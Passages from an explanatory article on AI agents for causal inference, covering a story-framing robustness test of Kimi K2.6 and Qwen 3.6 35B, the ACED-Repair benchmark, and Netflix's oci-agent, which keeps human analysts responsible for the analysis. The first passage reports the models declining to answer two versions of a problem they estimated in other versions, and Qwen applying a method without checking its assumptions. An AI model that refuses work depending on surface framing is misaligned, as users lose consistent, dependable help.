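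Leban and colleagues tested whether agents rely on a problem's structure by telling four different stories about the same graph and numbers. On most of ten problems, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B gave the same or nearly the same answer to all four versions. But in a front-door problem, both models declined to answer the same two versions and attempted an estimate for the other two. In another problem, Qwen rightly judged an effect unidentifiable in three versions. The fourth mentioned rain gauges and satellites that measure hidden rainfall, and Qwen applied a method for using such measurements without checking the method's assumptions. An agent that picks its method from familiar details could do well on textbook cases and fail on a real one that only resembles them.

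ACED-Repair can't test knowledge of a real domain, because it assigns causal roles to realistic names at random. Knowing a lot about greenhouses doesn't help an agent and may mislead it. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent investigates an unfamiliar system. A company would also want to know whether the agent can use what people already know about the company's own system.

### Netflix's agent for observational studies

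Netflix has released oci-agent, an open-source agent for estimating effects from data without a randomised experiment. According to Alford's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, a person supplies the data and an analysis plan. One part of the system then carries out the analysis while another criticises it, and the agent writes a report and suggests next steps. thenote.app's *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* reports that the agent first describes the ideal randomised experiment, which shows what assumptions the available data would need to satisfy.

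The agent takes over repetitive work such as sensitivity analysis and tracking repeated attempts. Human analysts still frame the question and evaluate the results, according to Open Source For You's *Netflix Open-Sources oci-agent For Observational Causal Inference*. Taikai Takeda, a software engineering director at Indeed, says the agent guides the user through the right steps and leaves a record for experts to verify (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

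This division keeps people responsible for the choices that GPT-5.3 most often got wrong in Sawarni and colleagues' test. But it helps only if the analyst knows enough to catch mistakes in the plan. If the plan adjusts for severity recorded a week after treatment, a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders won't reveal the error, because the problem is a variable the analysis already includes.
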